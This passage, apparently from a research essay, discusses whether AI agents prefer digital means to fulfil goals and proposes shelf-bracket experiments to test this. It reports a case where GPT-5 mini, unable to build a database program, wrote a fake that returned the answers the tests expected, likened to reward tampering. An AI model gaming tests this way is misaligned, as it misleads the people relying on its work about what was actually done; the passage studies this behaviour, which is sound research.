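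In the cases closest to the fulfilment claim, a system passed a check without doing what the check was meant to test, much like an agent that tampers with its reward. In one of the SysAdmin tasks, GPT-5 mini could not build a database program, so it wrote a fake one that gave the answers the tests expected. Choosing the fake because it was easier to make resembles preferring a digital paperclip because it uses fewer resources, except that the real program would also have been digital.

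A proper test would need an agent that could act both physically and digitally. Suppose it has to design a shelf bracket on a fixed budget and can either print prototypes or run equally accurate simulations. In some runs a prototype uses a hundred times as much of the budget as a simulation, and in others the ratio is reversed. If the agent switched to prototypes when they used less of the budget, this would support Omohundro's view that efficiency leads agents to choose digital means. If it kept running simulations even when they used more, a habit from training on text and code would be a more likely explanation.

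The researchers could test the fulfilment claim by asking the agent for a bracket that holds up a particular shelf and letting it submit either a design file or a printed bracket. An agent that always submitted the file might have a goal that a file could satisfy, or it might have misunderstood the request. If it still submitted the file after the researchers explained that the shelf had to stay up, a misunderstanding would be less likely.
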